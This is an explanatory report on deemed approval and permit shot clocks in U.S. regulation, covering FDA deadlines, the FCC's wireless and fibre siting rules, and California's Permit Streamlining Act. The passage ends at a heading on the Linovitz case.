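# Deemed approval and shot clocks: what happens when a regulator misses its deadline

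## What can follow when a regulator misses a deadline

Many activities, such as putting up a wireless mast, selling a new medicine or building on a plot of land, need a regulator's permission. Laws often set a deadline for the regulator's decision. Under some of these laws, an application counts as approved if the regulator misses the deadline. Others leave the applicant waiting, and a few treat the lack of a decision as a refusal. A more recent question is whether automatic approval would suit government review of new AI models.

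Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines may be sold in the United States, 180 days to process an application for a generic drug. The agency fell behind on all of them, and the manufacturer Barr Laboratories sued. The FDA conceded that it had repeatedly missed the deadline, but in 1991 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to order it to act. According to *Agency Delay*, a 2018 Congressional Research Service guide, the judges reasoned that an order would only put Barr at the head of the queue and move everybody else back one place. Barr had to keep waiting. If the law had instead treated an application as approved once the deadline passed, Barr could have started selling on day 181, whether or not the FDA had finished checking the drug.

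A fixed period of this kind is called a *shot clock*, regardless of what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. The name comes from basketball, where a team must shoot before its time is up. The *default* is the legal result when the deadline passes without a decision, and it determines whether the applicant may proceed or must keep waiting. *Deemed approval* is the default under which the application counts as approved. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American wireless networks, calls this "deemed granted", and the term in European law is "tacit authorisation".

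The length of a deadline and the consequence of missing it are separate choices. A legislature can set a short deadline with no consequence, or a long one that ends in deemed approval, and the long one may well worry the regulator more. Congress has also chosen different consequences. In 1984 it gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a deadline for rules on certain ways of disposing of hazardous waste, and provided that those methods would become illegal if the agency missed it. In 1990 it gave the FDA 24 months to finish its rules on food labels, or the agency's own draft would become binding. Lawyers call such clauses *hammers*. They concern general rules rather than applications, but in both settings lawmakers must decide who should bear the consequences if the agency does not act. Under the 1984 law, it was the companies with waste to dispose of. Automatic consequences are therefore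 not inherently deregulatory. In an article presented in Public Citizen's *Brad Lipton paper on Dodd-Frank as a statutory hammer*, Brad Lipton of the Roosevelt Institute calls on Congress to write more hammers so that lawsuits cannot keep regulation from taking effect.

### The life of a clock

North Carolina's Senate Bill 1047, which the state Senate passed in 2026, contains most of the stages that a clock can have. Overcash's opinion piece *Rezoning should require a vote, not an expired clock* describes them. After a developer files an application, the local government has seven days for a *completeness check*, which covers whether the file contains everything the rules require but not whether the project deserves approval. Set periods follow for staff to review the plans and for the developer to respond, and then the government has a final 90 days to decide. If it does not decide in that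 time, the application counts as approved.

The completeness check often determines when the main clock starts. According to the Housing Affordability Institute's *Permit Shot Clock*, Florida gives local governments 30 days for this check and then 120 days to decide, or 180 if the project needs a public hearing. A "120-day" clock can therefore mean 150 days from filing even if the application is complete, and much longer if a document is missing.

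Once the clock is running, two things can push the deadline back. *Tolling* pauses the count, usually while the applicant supplies missing information. If a reviewer asks a question on day 40 of a 90-day clock and the answer takes 25 days, the decision is due on day 115. An *extension* adds days without pausing the count. Minnesota gives most local bodies 60 days to act and allows up to 60 more. The North Carolina bill would permit extensions only with the applicant's consent, and for no more than six months. Applicants may feel pressure to consent, because insisting on the original deadline risks a *protective denial*, in which the regulator refuses an application because time is running out, not because it failed on its merits. Some applicants instead *withdraw and resubmit* the application, which restarts the clock from zero.

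When a deadline passes, the parties may dispute whether the regulator ran out of time. *Workers' comp board can't extend its own deadline, court rules* (Santiago, 2026) reports a case from California. On 23 March 2023 an employer asked the state's Workers' Compensation Appeals Board to reconsider an award to a disabled worker, and the law gave the board 60 days. The board said it did not learn of the petition until about 15 June, and it granted the petition 144 days after filing. In August 2026 the Supreme Court of California held that this was too late because the petition had failed automatically on day 60. The board had argued that an administrative slip paused, or "tolled", the clock. The court answered that this kind of tolling exists to help people who miss a deadline for going to court, and that a board able to toll its own deadline could extend it without end. An insurers' association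 also objected to the "grant-for-study" orders, which the board had been using to give itself more time. The same objection applies to other shot clocks, because a regulator could meet every deadline without deciding anything if a holding reply counted as a decision.

### What the law can attach to a missed deadline

Lawmakers have at least seven options, and they can combine them.

| Consequence | What happens when the clock runs out | Applicant's position the next day | Illustration |
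|---|---|---|---|
| None | The regulator keeps the file | Waits | The 180 days that Congress suggested for immigration benefits |
| Lawsuit to compel a decision | A court may order the regulator to decide, but not what to decide | Waits, and pays for a lawyer | Barr Laboratories' suit over generic drugs |
| Report to the legislature | The regulator must account for its lateness | Waits | An agency head explains a backlog to a committee |
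| Fee refund | The regulator returns some or all of the fee | Waits, with money back | Development applications in Florida |
| Transfer to another reviewer | Another body takes over the file | Waits for the new reviewer | A state agency takes over from a city |
| Deemed approval | The application counts as approved | May proceed | Land-use applications in Minnesota |
| Deemed denial | The application counts as refused | May not proceed, but may be able to appeal | Petitions to the California appeals board |

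Only deemed approval and deemed denial settle the application. Deemed denial is a loss for the applicant, but it lets them go to court. In California, the losing party has 45 days from the automatic denial to take the matter to the Court of Appeal. If the regulator simply leaves the application undecided, the applicant may have no decision to appeal.

A lawsuit to compel a decision is a limited remedy. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how U.S. federal agencies work, a court can order an agency to do something it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. According to the Congressional Research Service, when Congress has set no deadline, most courts weigh six factors, including the length of the delay, any danger to health and the other work the agency would have to put aside. The D.C. Circuit listed those factors in 1984, in a case where it tolerated a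 five-year delay. When Congress has set a deadline, the courts disagree. The Tenth Circuit, ruling on a late decision about habitat for the Rio Grande silvery minnow, held that judges must order the agency to act, even though officials blamed a backlog from a 13-month spending freeze imposed by Congress. The D.C. Circuit weighs the factors even when there is a deadline, which is why Barr lost. Neither court can dictate the content of the agency's decision.

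Congress has also tried penalizing officials personally. The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) records that he signed the federal permitting law on 3 December 2026. In the version the Senate passed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026), missed deadlines in environmental reviews can lead to a reallocation of staff time. If the delay lasts long enough, the head of a key permitting agency is barred from traveling more than 25 miles from headquarters. Natural disasters and long government shutdowns excuse a delay, but staff shortages and small budgets do not. These penalties may make the agency act sooner, but they do not give the applicant a permit.

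A less familiar approach is to reward agencies for meeting deadlines. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, proposes that courts scrutinise an agency's rules less strictly when the agency finishes them on time. An understaffed agency could then spend less effort preparing for litigation, but the lighter scrutiny would give weaker protection against bad rules.

### Licences and notify-and-wait

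Deemed approval not only speeds up a permit but also changes the kind of permission the law requires. Under a *licence*, nobody may begin until the regulator approves. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) calls the usual form a "specific permit", for which the agency gathers facts about one applicant's plan, deliberates, and issues a permit for that applicant alone. It contrasts this with a "general permit", which allows a whole category of activity in advance. *Notify-and-wait* lies between the two. A company tells the regulator what it intends to do, waits for a fixed period, and may then go ahead unless the regulator objects.

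A regulator that reviews a bad project in time can stop it under either a licence or notify-and-wait. The two systems differ when the regulator does not act. Suppose it receives 100 applications and reviews 80 before the deadline. The other 20 applicants must keep waiting under an ordinary licence, but can start their projects under notify-and-wait. They can also start if the legislature adds deemed approval to the licence, even though the statute still calls the permission a licence.

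Licensing with deemed approval still differs from notify-and-wait in some ways. A licence applicant normally has to show that the project meets the legal standard, and the regulator can refuse if the evidence falls short. Under notify-and-wait, the regulator more often has to find grounds to object. A regulator that grants a licence can also usually attach conditions, whereas an approval by expiry can carry only the conditions already in the law or the application. But these differences matter little if nobody has read the application.

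### The case for and the case against

The argument for deemed approval begins with the harm that delay does to applicants. Overcash points out that while an application waits, the land lies idle and the applicant's loans lapse, and that a local government that never decides has in practice refused without having to give a reason. *London's Delay Tax*, by Dumitriu and McCarron for the campaign group Britain Remade, examined 10,606 London planning applications for developments of 25 homes or fewer and found that councils decided 55% of them late, by 20 weeks on average. A small builder is unlikely to sue over a 20-week delay, and might not win. Deemed approval takes effect without a lawsuit, gives the regulator a strong reason to prioritize the application, and gives the applicant a date to plan around.

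But deemed approval involves no judgment about the project. The people a permit system protects, such as neighbours, patients or workers, lose that protection through no fault of their own, and they may not know that a deadline was approaching. Overcash, who favours firm deadlines, would accept deemed approval for permits decided by objective standards but not for rezoning, which in North Carolina is an act of lawmaking with a public hearing and a vote by elected members. Deadlines also don't add staff, so a regulator with too few people can meet them by neglecting other duties, denying applications to prevent automatic approval, or reviewing them less closely.

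Much of the disagreement is about why regulators are late. Deemed approval removes the benefit of stalling, but it cannot supply the reviewers an overloaded agency lacks. Wu similarly argues that penalties in general work best when Congress suspects an agency of shirking and the agency has the resources to comply, or when Congress is willing to let other work suffer. Lateness alone does not reveal the cause. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Dodd-Frank Act called for more than 400 rules within a year, and by May 2023 agencies had written 224. Critics blamed the regulators, who replied that the deadlines had been too short.

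### What Gersen and O'Connell found

The fullest evidence on how deadlines affect American agencies comes from Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*. They assembled data on federal rulemaking, the process by which agencies write general regulations, and found that about 8% of rulemakings had a statutory deadline. Most of the deadlines applied to a handful of agencies, the EPA most of all, and they tended to be for the more important rules. *A Race for the Regs*, a later study of laws from 1995 to 2014, found that Congress is more likely to set rulemaking deadlines when one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

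The Congressional Research Service cites the study's finding that agencies met only 27% of these deadlines from 1988 to 2003. On average they finished 386 days late, and 508 days late for significant rules. Deadlines still sped up rulemaking by around 100 days on average, against a typical length of 511 days, though the gain was smaller for many agencies. A deadline can evidently change an agency's priorities even when the agency misses it.

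Gersen and O'Connell argue that when resources are limited, deadlines draw staff away from work that has no deadline. They also found that agencies under a deadline made more use of interim final rules, which take effect before the public has had its usual chance to comment, and they warn that decisions may get worse. They reported that some judges examine a rule less strictly when the agency was working to a deadline. Wu later searched federal appeals decisions up to March 2024 and found that only two of 103 cases supported this, so agencies working to a deadline should probably not count on leniency.

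These figures cover agencies writing rules, not deciding applications, and most of the deadlines had no automatic consequence. They are good evidence that a deadline alone speeds up an agency only modestly. Hammers seem to be more effective. The FDA habitually missed deadlines but came close to meeting the one for its food-label rules, which had a hammer. But that hammer put the agency's own draft into force, whereas deemed approval puts into force whatever the applicant asked for.

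## Wireless masts and antennas: the FCC's shot clocks

An American city has 60 days to answer a company that applies to attach a small antenna to an existing lamp post. If the city misses the deadline, the application counts as approved, provided the lamp post already carries wireless equipment and the change is minor. If the lamp post has no wireless equipment, the company has to sue. The FCC wrote both rules, and in 2025 it asked whether missed deadlines should also lead to automatic approval for lamp posts without wireless equipment.

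### Why a federal agency sets deadlines for city halls

The FCC gives wireless companies the right to use radio spectrum, but cities and counties control where masts and antennas go. Local governments answer to the neighbours who have to look at a mast, while many of the callers who depend on it live elsewhere or are driving past. Delay in one town can also hold up building in another, because companies use the same crews and money for all their projects.

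Congress tried to balance these interests in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. It left siting decisions with local governments but restricted how they could use that power. The FCC's *Build America* (2025), a notice seeking comment on new wireless rules, sets out the restrictions. Local governments may not discriminate unreasonably among competing providers or prohibit wireless service, whether outright or in effect. They must also act on each application "within a reasonable period of time", given what the applicant wants to build. If they refuse unlawfully or fail to act, the company has 30 days to go to court, and the court must handle the case quickly.

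Congress did not say how many days were reasonable. A company could sue a city over a "failure to act", but it had no clear way to tell when a slow review counted as a failure to act. If it sued in the fourth month, the city could reply that it was still reviewing the application.

### The 2009 deadlines and the Supreme Court

In 2009 the FCC set specific deadlines for local governments. They had 90 days to decide on a *collocation*, which means adding equipment to an existing structure, and 150 days for other applications, chiefly new towers. A local government that missed the deadline counted as having failed to act, and the company could sue.

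These deadlines are *rebuttable presumptions*. When a local government misses one, the judge presumes the delay was unreasonable, but the government can try to show that the application needed more time. The wireless industry had asked for deemed approval instead. The FCC refused because Congress had told companies to go to court over a failure to act and had left the remedy to judges.

Arlington, Texas, challenged the ruling, arguing that the FCC had no authority to interpret this part of the law. A federal appeals court upheld the deadlines in 2012, and the Supreme Court affirmed that decision in 2013. In *City of Arlington v. FCC*, a majority of the justices held that courts should defer to an agency's reading of a statute that is ambiguous about the agency's own powers. The justices did not consider whether 90 or 150 days was the right length.

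In 2024 the Supreme Court abandoned this kind of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, but left in place earlier decisions that relied on it. The 2009 deadlines are therefore harder to challenge than any new ones would be. If the FCC now wants to add deemed approval, it will have to persuade judges that its reading of the statute is the best one.

### Automatic approval for minor changes

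Congress went further in 2012, but only for existing sites. Under section 6409(a) of the Spectrum Act, a local government "may not deny, and shall approve" a request to modify a tower or base station if the change does not substantially alter the structure's physical dimensions. Congress also told the FCC to implement and enforce this provision.

The FCC's 2014 rules cover adding, removing or replacing transmission equipment, and they give the local government 60 days to approve or deny a request. If it does neither, the request is "deemed granted". A change does not qualify if it exceeds set limits on height, width or equipment cabinets, involves digging outside the existing site, spoils the structure's disguise, or breaks a condition of the original approval. However, such a condition cannot block a change that is within the size limits.

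The FCC allowed automatic approval for minor changes but not for new towers largely because the two statutes are worded differently. A city may turn down a new tower for many lawful reasons, so automatic approval would take away a decision that Congress had left to the city. For a minor change, officials only have to check whether the request qualifies, and if it does, they must approve it. The FCC reasoned in 2014 that a city that delayed such a request indefinitely was in effect denying it, which Congress had forbidden. Section 6409(a), which covers minor changes, also lacks the other statute's clause that sends companies to court when a city fails to act.

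Mistakes are also likely to do less harm, because the town has already reviewed the original structure and can still enforce its building and safety codes against the new equipment.

Montgomery County, Maryland, argued that the 2014 rule was unconstitutional because it forced local officials to carry out a federal programme. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, rejected that argument in *Montgomery County v. FCC* (2015). A deemed approval takes effect under federal law without any action by local officials. This avoided a constitutional problem that a direct order to issue permits might have raised.

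#### The fight over what counts as minor

Because a missed deadline means approval only for minor changes, applicants and local governments have a reason to fight over what counts as minor. The longest dispute is about disguises. Some towers are made to look like pine trees or flagpoles, and a change that defeats such a "concealment element" does not count as minor. In 2020 the FCC said that the term covered only features meant to make a structure look like something other than a wireless site. Many cities had read it more broadly, to include a fence or a position behind trees.

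The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld most of that ruling in 2024 in *League of California Cities v. FCC*. But it sent back the definition of concealment, which it regarded as a new rule that the FCC could not adopt without public comment. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that supports faster siting, argues that the decision gave local governments more room to call a change substantial and refuse it. It cites Albemarle County, Virginia, which requires officials to deny applications unless the design minimizes visibility.

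In 2025 the FCC proposed to write its narrower definition into the rules. The definition affects whether an application is automatically approved when a town misses its deadline. Suppose a town approved a tower on condition that it stay hidden behind a line of trees, and the owner now wants a permitted extension that would rise above them. Under the proposal the town could not refuse, because the owner cannot reasonably replace mature trees with taller ones. If the condition had been a fence, the town could ask the owner to make a reasonable effort to extend it.

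### Small antennas: a shorter clock without automatic approval

By 2018 companies were preparing their 5G networks, which rely partly on *small cells*, low-powered antennas that each cover a short distance. A company may need hundreds of them in one city. The FCC's definition generally covers equipment on structures up to 50 feet high, if each antenna is at most three cubic feet and the other equipment totals at most 28 cubic feet.

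In its 2018 *Small Cell Order*, the FCC gave local governments 60 days to act on an application for a small cell on an existing structure and 90 days for one on a new structure. It kept the older periods of 90 and 150 days for larger equipment. The clock starts when the company submits the application, whether or not the city considers it complete. Companies may also file small cell applications in batches. The same deadlines apply to a batch, so a city that receives 40 applications at once needs enough staff to review them all in that time.

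A city that misses a small-cell deadline has legally failed to act, as under the 2009 ruling, and is also presumed to have unlawfully prohibited wireless service. The FCC expected that cities would then issue the permits without further delay, or that companies would have a "straightforward case" in court. The FCC thought there "may be merit" in deemed approval but declined to adopt it, and said it might return to the idea if the new deadlines proved too weak.

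Local governments challenged the order in court because they thought it intruded on their powers, while wireless companies objected to its lack of deemed approval. In *City of Portland v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit upheld the deadlines and the FCC's decision to leave out deemed approval, but struck down parts of the order that limited local rules on appearance.

### One antenna under each rule

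When a company asks to put a small antenna on a city lamp post, section 6409(a) applies if the post already holds approved wireless equipment and the addition stays within the size limits. The *Small Cell Order* applies if the post is bare. Both give the city 60 days to decide.

| Stage | Post with existing equipment | Bare post |
|---|---|---|
| Company files | The 60 days start | The 60 days start |
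| Documents are missing | The city has 30 days to say so, and the clock then pauses | The city has 10 days to say so, and the clock then restarts from zero when the company supplies them |
| Day 60 passes without a decision | The application counts as approved | The city has presumptively broken the law, but the company has no permit |
| Company's next step | It notifies the city in writing, which brings the approval into effect | It sues within 30 days or keeps waiting |
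| City's response | It may sue, for example to argue that the change was not minor | It may argue in court that it needed more time |
| Remedy | The approval stands unless a court sets it aside | A judge decides whether to order the permit |

Under section 1.6100 of the FCC's rules, the approval has no effect until the company notifies the city in writing, after the deadline, that the application has been deemed granted. The city therefore learns before construction starts that it has missed the deadline, and it has a chance to object. The rule does not require notice to neighbours.

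The main difference is who has to sue. For the bare post, the company must pay for a lawsuit and wait for the result, and it may decide that one small antenna is not worth the trouble. For the other post, the city must sue. A city with too few reviewers may also have too few lawyers to do this, so some approvals that a court would have overturned will probably stand.

Companies that sue over a presumption cannot be sure of getting a permit. In 2022 a federal judge found that the town of Colonie, New York, had missed its deadline on an AT&T small cell, and ordered it to approve the application and issue all the permits immediately. A year later a judge in California made the same finding against Berkeley in a case brought by Verizon, but refused to order the permit yet and postponed the question of a remedy until the court had decided another of Verizon's claims. The FCC had said in 2018 that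 it would not dictate the outcome of particular cases.

A city can also avoid the presumption by refusing in time. Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the network builder ExteNet had agreed to extend a deadline, and on the last day of the extension the city denied the application as incomplete. ExteNet argued that this broke the shot-clock rules, which require a city to point out missing documents early. In 2020 a federal judge rejected that argument, holding that a city that gives no early warning loses the right to stop the clock but can still deny the application. The denial looks much like a protective denial, and deemed approval would not have prevented it, because the city decided before the time ran out.

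### The 2025 proposal

In September 2025 the FCC returned to the question of whether to extend deemed approval to all siting applications, which it had left open, but it did not draft a rule. It asked whether the existing clocks were preventing unreasonable delay, whether it should reconsider its 2018 decision, and what legal authority it would have for a change. One possible basis was the 1996 Act's ban on prohibiting wireless service, on the theory that unreasonable delay has that effect. The agency also asked whether to extend its small-cell reforms to large towers, and how often cities wait until the clock has almost run out before telling an applicant that documents are missing.

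The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked for deemed approval on every wireless siting clock. It argued that the present system delays investment by making companies litigate before they can build. It also asked the FCC to declare that a company's notice of deemed approval is a valid permit. Without such a declaration, an applicant may have a legal right to build but no permit to show a building inspector or an electricity supplier, and may end up in court after all if they will not accept the notice.

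CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, told the FCC that companies still had trouble getting all their permits within the deadlines. Carr (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, defended further streamlining as effective and necessary. CTIA credits the 2018 reforms with a 110% increase in small cells, and counted 24% more cell sites in operation by 2024. But companies were building their 5G networks in the same years and would have added many antennas anyway. The main siting clocks for small cells also had no deemed approval. If the 2018 deadlines do deserve credit for the growth, that weakens the argument that deadlines are ineffective without automatic approval.

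Local governments objected to the clocks as well as to stronger penalties. Seamus Dowdall, who handles telecommunications for the National Association of Counties, argues that an inflexible federal deadline combined with limits on fees would increase the burden on staff and reduce oversight, putting the public at risk. The fee limits let a local government recover its reasonable costs, so part of this dispute is about which costs are reasonable. But a county that must hire reviewers before applications arrive could still lose money, especially if the number of applications varies from month to month.

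Congress has also considered a bill with its own shot clock. Groups representing mayors, cities and counties opposed it and complained that it placed no matching obligations on the companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Commerce Committee Clears Broadband Permitting Bills* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Local Orgs Happy to See Broadband Permitting Bill Stalled* (2026) reports that the House Rules Committee postponed the bill in April 2026, which kept it from a floor vote.

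The FCC aimed to have final wireless rules in effect by 2 November 2026 but warned that its dates could change, according to *FCC Agenda Targets November to Finalize Wireless Siting Rules* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). It seems to have missed that target. On 30 September it voted on a separate matter (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Rolls Back Environmental Reviews to Speed Wireless Deployments*), and the December votes highlighted in *FCC to Vote on Satellite Reciprocity, Spectrum Sharing* (Neenan, 2026) concerned satellites, spectrum and broadcast ownership. No final siting order appears to have been reported by early December 2026, so deemed approval under the FCC's wireless siting rules probably still covers only minor changes to existing sites.

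### Fibre and other cables: 120 days

Wired networks come under a different part of the 1996 Act, section 253, which forbids local requirements that prohibit telecommunications service but does not oblige local governments to act within a reasonable period. In June 2026 the FCC proposed giving them 120 days to decide all the applications a company needs to run cables along or under a particular public street. A local government that missed the deadline would be presumed to have unlawfully prohibited service, though it could try to rebut the presumption. The FCC's notice, *Build America* (2026), does not propose deemed approval.

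The FCC chose 120 days to mark the point at which delay leads companies to cancel projects or cut them back, not the time a review ought to take. Companies had suggested limits between 30 and 150 days, and the agency picked one towards the upper end. Courts had already accepted that delay can amount to prohibition, but in a much more extreme case than the FCC's presumption covers, which begins on day 121. In 2002 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, ruled against the city of White Plains, where the company had first applied for a franchise about a decade earlier.

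Local governments reply that the FCC is reading a deadline into a law that has none. Congress wrote "a reasonable period of time" into the section on wireless siting but left it out of section 253, the general ban on prohibiting service. They add that if the ban already implied a deadline, Congress would not have needed to write a separate one for wireless. The FCC could answer that the wireless provision sets a stricter standard for one kind of application, while the general ban covers only delays bad enough to stop service. That answer is plausible, but it depends on good evidence that harm begins at 120 days, and most of the evidence the agency cites comes from companies' own accounts.

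A single clock for several permits would also let applicants file some applications so late that the city has little time to review them. The proposed 120 days would start with the first application, or with the first step that the local government requires. The FCC gave the example of a company that applies for permission to use the street on day 1 and for an excavation permit on day 118. Without an extension, the city would have two days to consider the excavation. Under a presumption, the city could explain this to a judge or to the FCC, but under deemed approval the company would get its permit unless the rules provided for late filings.

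Some local governments want the clock to start only when an application is complete. Companies object that a city could then delay the start indefinitely by never declaring the application complete. A compromise in the record would start the clock on filing, but pause it if the city identified the missing items within 30 days.

#### Why the FCC left out deemed approval

The FCC said it left out deemed approval because it expected the presumption to be enough, since many local governments already decide within 120 days, and because it preferred to move in stages, as it had in 2018. It was also unsure whether it had the power to impose deemed approval. Section 253 lets the agency override a local requirement, but the law does not expressly let it order a city to grant a permit.

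Even the presumption may be hard to enforce. If a city has just not acted on an application, there may be no local law or rule for the FCC to override. A federal judge in South Carolina raised this difficulty in 2020, when the network builder Crown Castle sued the city of Charleston. Appeals courts also disagree about whether companies can sue under section 253: the Sixth Circuit has ruled that they cannot, while the Fifth Circuit allows them to seek a court order against a local requirement. Wireless companies don't have this problem, because Congress gave them an explicit right to sue.

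In 2007 the FCC adopted a middle course for cable television. A local authority has 90 days to decide a new competitor's franchise application if the company already has access to the streets, and 180 days if it does not. If the authority misses the deadline, the company receives an interim franchise and may start offering service while the authority continues its review. Interim approval suits activities that can stop if the authority later refuses the application. It seems less suited to work that is hard to undo, such as digging a trench across a main road.

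Comments on the wireline proposal were due on 21 September 2026 and replies on 5 November, according to the telecommunications consultancy JSI. Neenan (2026), in *Industry, Local Governments Still Disagree Strongly on Permitting*, found that the two sides still disagreed strongly after the first round of comments.

### How slow are local governments?

The companies reported some long delays in their filings to the FCC. Crown Castle said that Los Angeles takes nine months on average to issue a transportation department permit for underground fibre. T-Mobile said that in one Ohio city, 70 people in 13 departments must review each application. WISPA, a trade association for smaller internet providers, said that approvals can take months or years, and that in Ottawa County, Ohio, the permit is then valid for only 90 days.

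Other filings describe quick reviews. San Luis Obispo, California, processes digging and street-access permits in 15 working days on average. The Fiber Broadband Association, an industry group, praised Leawood, Kansas, for handling complete applications within one or two business days. ACA Connects, which represents smaller cable operators, said its members find most local agencies responsive.

These examples show that some reviews are very slow, but not how common slow reviews are or who is at fault. The internet provider Intrepid complained of long delays in several states, including Minnesota. Local authorities there replied that Intrepid had taken months to complete one application properly, and that the city had stayed in contact throughout. A national sample of applications, with the dates each was filed, completed and decided, would help settle such disputes.

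Arlington supplied figures on wasted staff time, which the companies' filings leave out. The city receives an average of 65 applications a year for wireless towers and approves nearly all of them, but companies use only 20 of the permits, and 43 applications end up abandoned or incomplete. For cables in public streets, companies file 609 applications a year and finish the work on 447. The city put the wasted staff time at about $35,000, a modest sum, but its lawyers added that whenever federal rules move telecommunications companies to the front of the line, other applicants have to wait, sometimes behind permits that nobody will use. Carr said in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026) that the FCC was also asking how to get companies to act quickly on the permits they receive.

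## State and local permits: California, Minnesota and Florida

State deadlines cover most of what people build, from a house extension to an apartment block, while the FCC's cover only one industry. In many states, missing a deadline has for decades meant automatic approval. California passed its Permit Streamlining Act in 1977. Minnesota followed in 1995, joining about two dozen other states, according to *The "60 Day Rule"* (2011), a risk-management memo for Minnesota cities. Florida gives its state agencies 90 days to decide on most kinds of licence.

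A project in California can wait for years without any deadline passing, even though the state's law looks as strict as the others. The clock for a decision often starts only after the city has finished a different task.

### When California's clock starts

The city first checks whether the application is complete. Under section 65943 of the Government Code (Counsel Stack, *California § 65943*), it has 30 calendar days to tell the applicant in writing whether anything is missing. If it misses that deadline, the application counts as complete. If something is missing, the city must list every item at once, may ask only for items on its published checklist, and cannot add new ones later. The city gets another 30 days each time the applicant resubmits, so if it replies on day 29 and the applicant takes ten days to answer, the completeness check alone can last 69 days.

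Cities and developers still fight over these rules. *Portions of the Permit Streamlining Act* (2026), a fact sheet from the state housing department (HCD), lists some of the department's interventions. In 2023 the department told Berkeley that calendar days include days when City Hall is closed. In 2024 it told Beverly Hills not to call an application incomplete for lacking a zoning request that wasn't on the city's checklist. Santa Barbara County first found the applications for the Richards Ranch development incomplete. The developer appealed and won, but the Superior Court of Santa Barbara notes that the county's board treated the application as complete only from 8 April 2025. A later completeness date can push back the deadlines that follow.

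For most projects, a complete application is not enough to start the clock for a decision. That clock runs from a step under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), which makes public agencies study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. The main periods, from Counsel Stack's *California § 65950*, are these:

| What starts the clock | Time to decide |
|---|---|
| The city certifies a full environmental impact report | 180 days, or 90 for housing and 60 for some mostly affordable housing |
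| The city adopts a "negative declaration", a finding of no significant environmental effect | 60 days |
| The city determines that the project is exempt from CEQA | 60 days |
| The city receives a complete application that it need only check against fixed standards | 60 days |
| Consultation with Native American tribes ends, for housing under a new CEQA exemption | 30 days in most cases |

In the first three rows, the city controls when its own deadline starts. It had no duty to decide until it agreed that environmental review was complete, which left many projects in what the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) calls "CEQA limbo". Automatic approval at the decision stage may even slow the review, because a cautious city can gain time by leaving the review unfinished. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1633* (2023) closed part of this gap by treating some failures to finish environmental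 review as a refusal that a housing developer can challenge in court.

A 2025 law, AB 130, went further by exempting many urban housing projects from CEQA and starting their 30-day deadline when tribal consultation ends, a date the city does not control. The city must offer to consult tribes within 14 days of receiving a complete application. The consultation period ends after 60 days if no tribe asks to consult, or after about 135 days if one does. Another law that year, AB 1007, shortened the deadlines for agencies that act after the city, such as a water district that must approve a connection, according to *Public Law Update* (2026).

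### One house, thirteen hearings

On 6 January 2022 a homeowner in Santa Barbara applied to rebuild a house on Ferrelo Road. The next-door neighbours objected to its size, and three years later the application was still before the city. The Superior Court of Santa Barbara's *Tentative Ruling* (2025) gives the dates, mostly from a brief by the homeowner's lawyers.

City staff found the application complete and exempt from CEQA on 1 December 2022, which started the 60-day clock almost eleven months after filing. The decision was due by 30 January 2023. The city's design board approved the basic design on 17 January, and the neighbours appealed to the City Council nine days later. The appeal paused the clock because the Act's deadlines do not apply to administrative appeals. The council formally rejected the appeal on 1 August. By the homeowner's count, four days then remained, so the house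 was automatically approved on 5 August 2023.

Nobody seems to have noticed when the deadline passed, and city bodies held nine more hearings. In June 2024 the planning commission voted against the house. The homeowner resubmitted the plans, the design board approved them, and the neighbours appealed again. On 10 January 2025, six days before the next hearing on that appeal, the homeowner's new lawyer pointed out that the deadline had passed. The city attorney agreed three days later, cancelled the hearing and said the city would process the building permit.

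The neighbours sued, and much of the case depended on when the clock had started. They argued that the design approval of January 2023 already counted as the city's decision, because the city's guidelines described it that way. They also argued that the project had changed from a remodel to a demolition, which needed a new CEQA exemption. The planning commission had never confirmed one, they said, so the clock for the new project had not started. The homeowner answered that a city could put off its deadline indefinitely if every stage of review had its own clock.

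The judge agreed with the homeowner in a tentative ruling in November 2025, holding that a city cannot divide one permit into stages and restart the deadline at each. A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, but if they adopted its reasoning, cities would lose an obvious way around the Act. Automatic approval did little to speed up this project. It mainly ended the neighbours' appeal three days before the planning commission could have decided it.

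### The neighbours' right to a hearing

The neighbours also argued that the city had violated their constitutional right to due process, which requires the government to give people notice and a hearing before taking away something important. They relied on the Supreme Court of California's *Horn v. County of Ventura* (1979), a case about a plan to split one property into four lots. County planners approved the plan in 1975 without telling the adjoining owners. Merlin Horn then bought the land next door and learned of the approval by chance. He complained that the new lots would interfere with his only access to the public streets, but the county board would discuss only sewers.

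The court held that approving the four lots depended on the facts of one piece of land, unlike a general zoning law, which affects many people and needs no individual hearings. The neighbours therefore had a right to notice and a hearing beforehand if the approval would substantially affect their property. The county had posted its environmental documents in public offices and sent notices to people who asked for them. The court found this inadequate because neighbours could not reasonably be expected to visit county offices regularly in case something there affected them.

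The other side had a good argument that the legislature could hardly have meant every neighbour to have a hearing first, since state law approved subdivision maps automatically if a local government missed its deadline. The court replied that the right to a hearing came from the Constitution, not the statute. It did not explain how the two rules could work together when a city does nothing, since there may then be no hearing, even though the neighbours have a right to one before approval takes effect.

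The legislature made automatic approval under the Streamlining Act depend on public notice. An older version of section 65956, published by Sierra County, allowed automatic approval only if "the public notice required by law has occurred". If the city did not act, the applicant could arrange the notice after giving the city seven days' warning. The city then had a final 60 days to decide.

An applicant who did not meet this condition could lose the permit. In *Mahon v. County of San Mateo* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that the public notice had to include a warning that the permit would be deemed approved if the county did not act. The applicants' notice did not meet this requirement, so the court ruled against them. According to the planning publication CP&DR, the judges declined to decide whether neighbours also had a due process right to that warning.

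#### Linovitz: the Coastal Commission runs out of time

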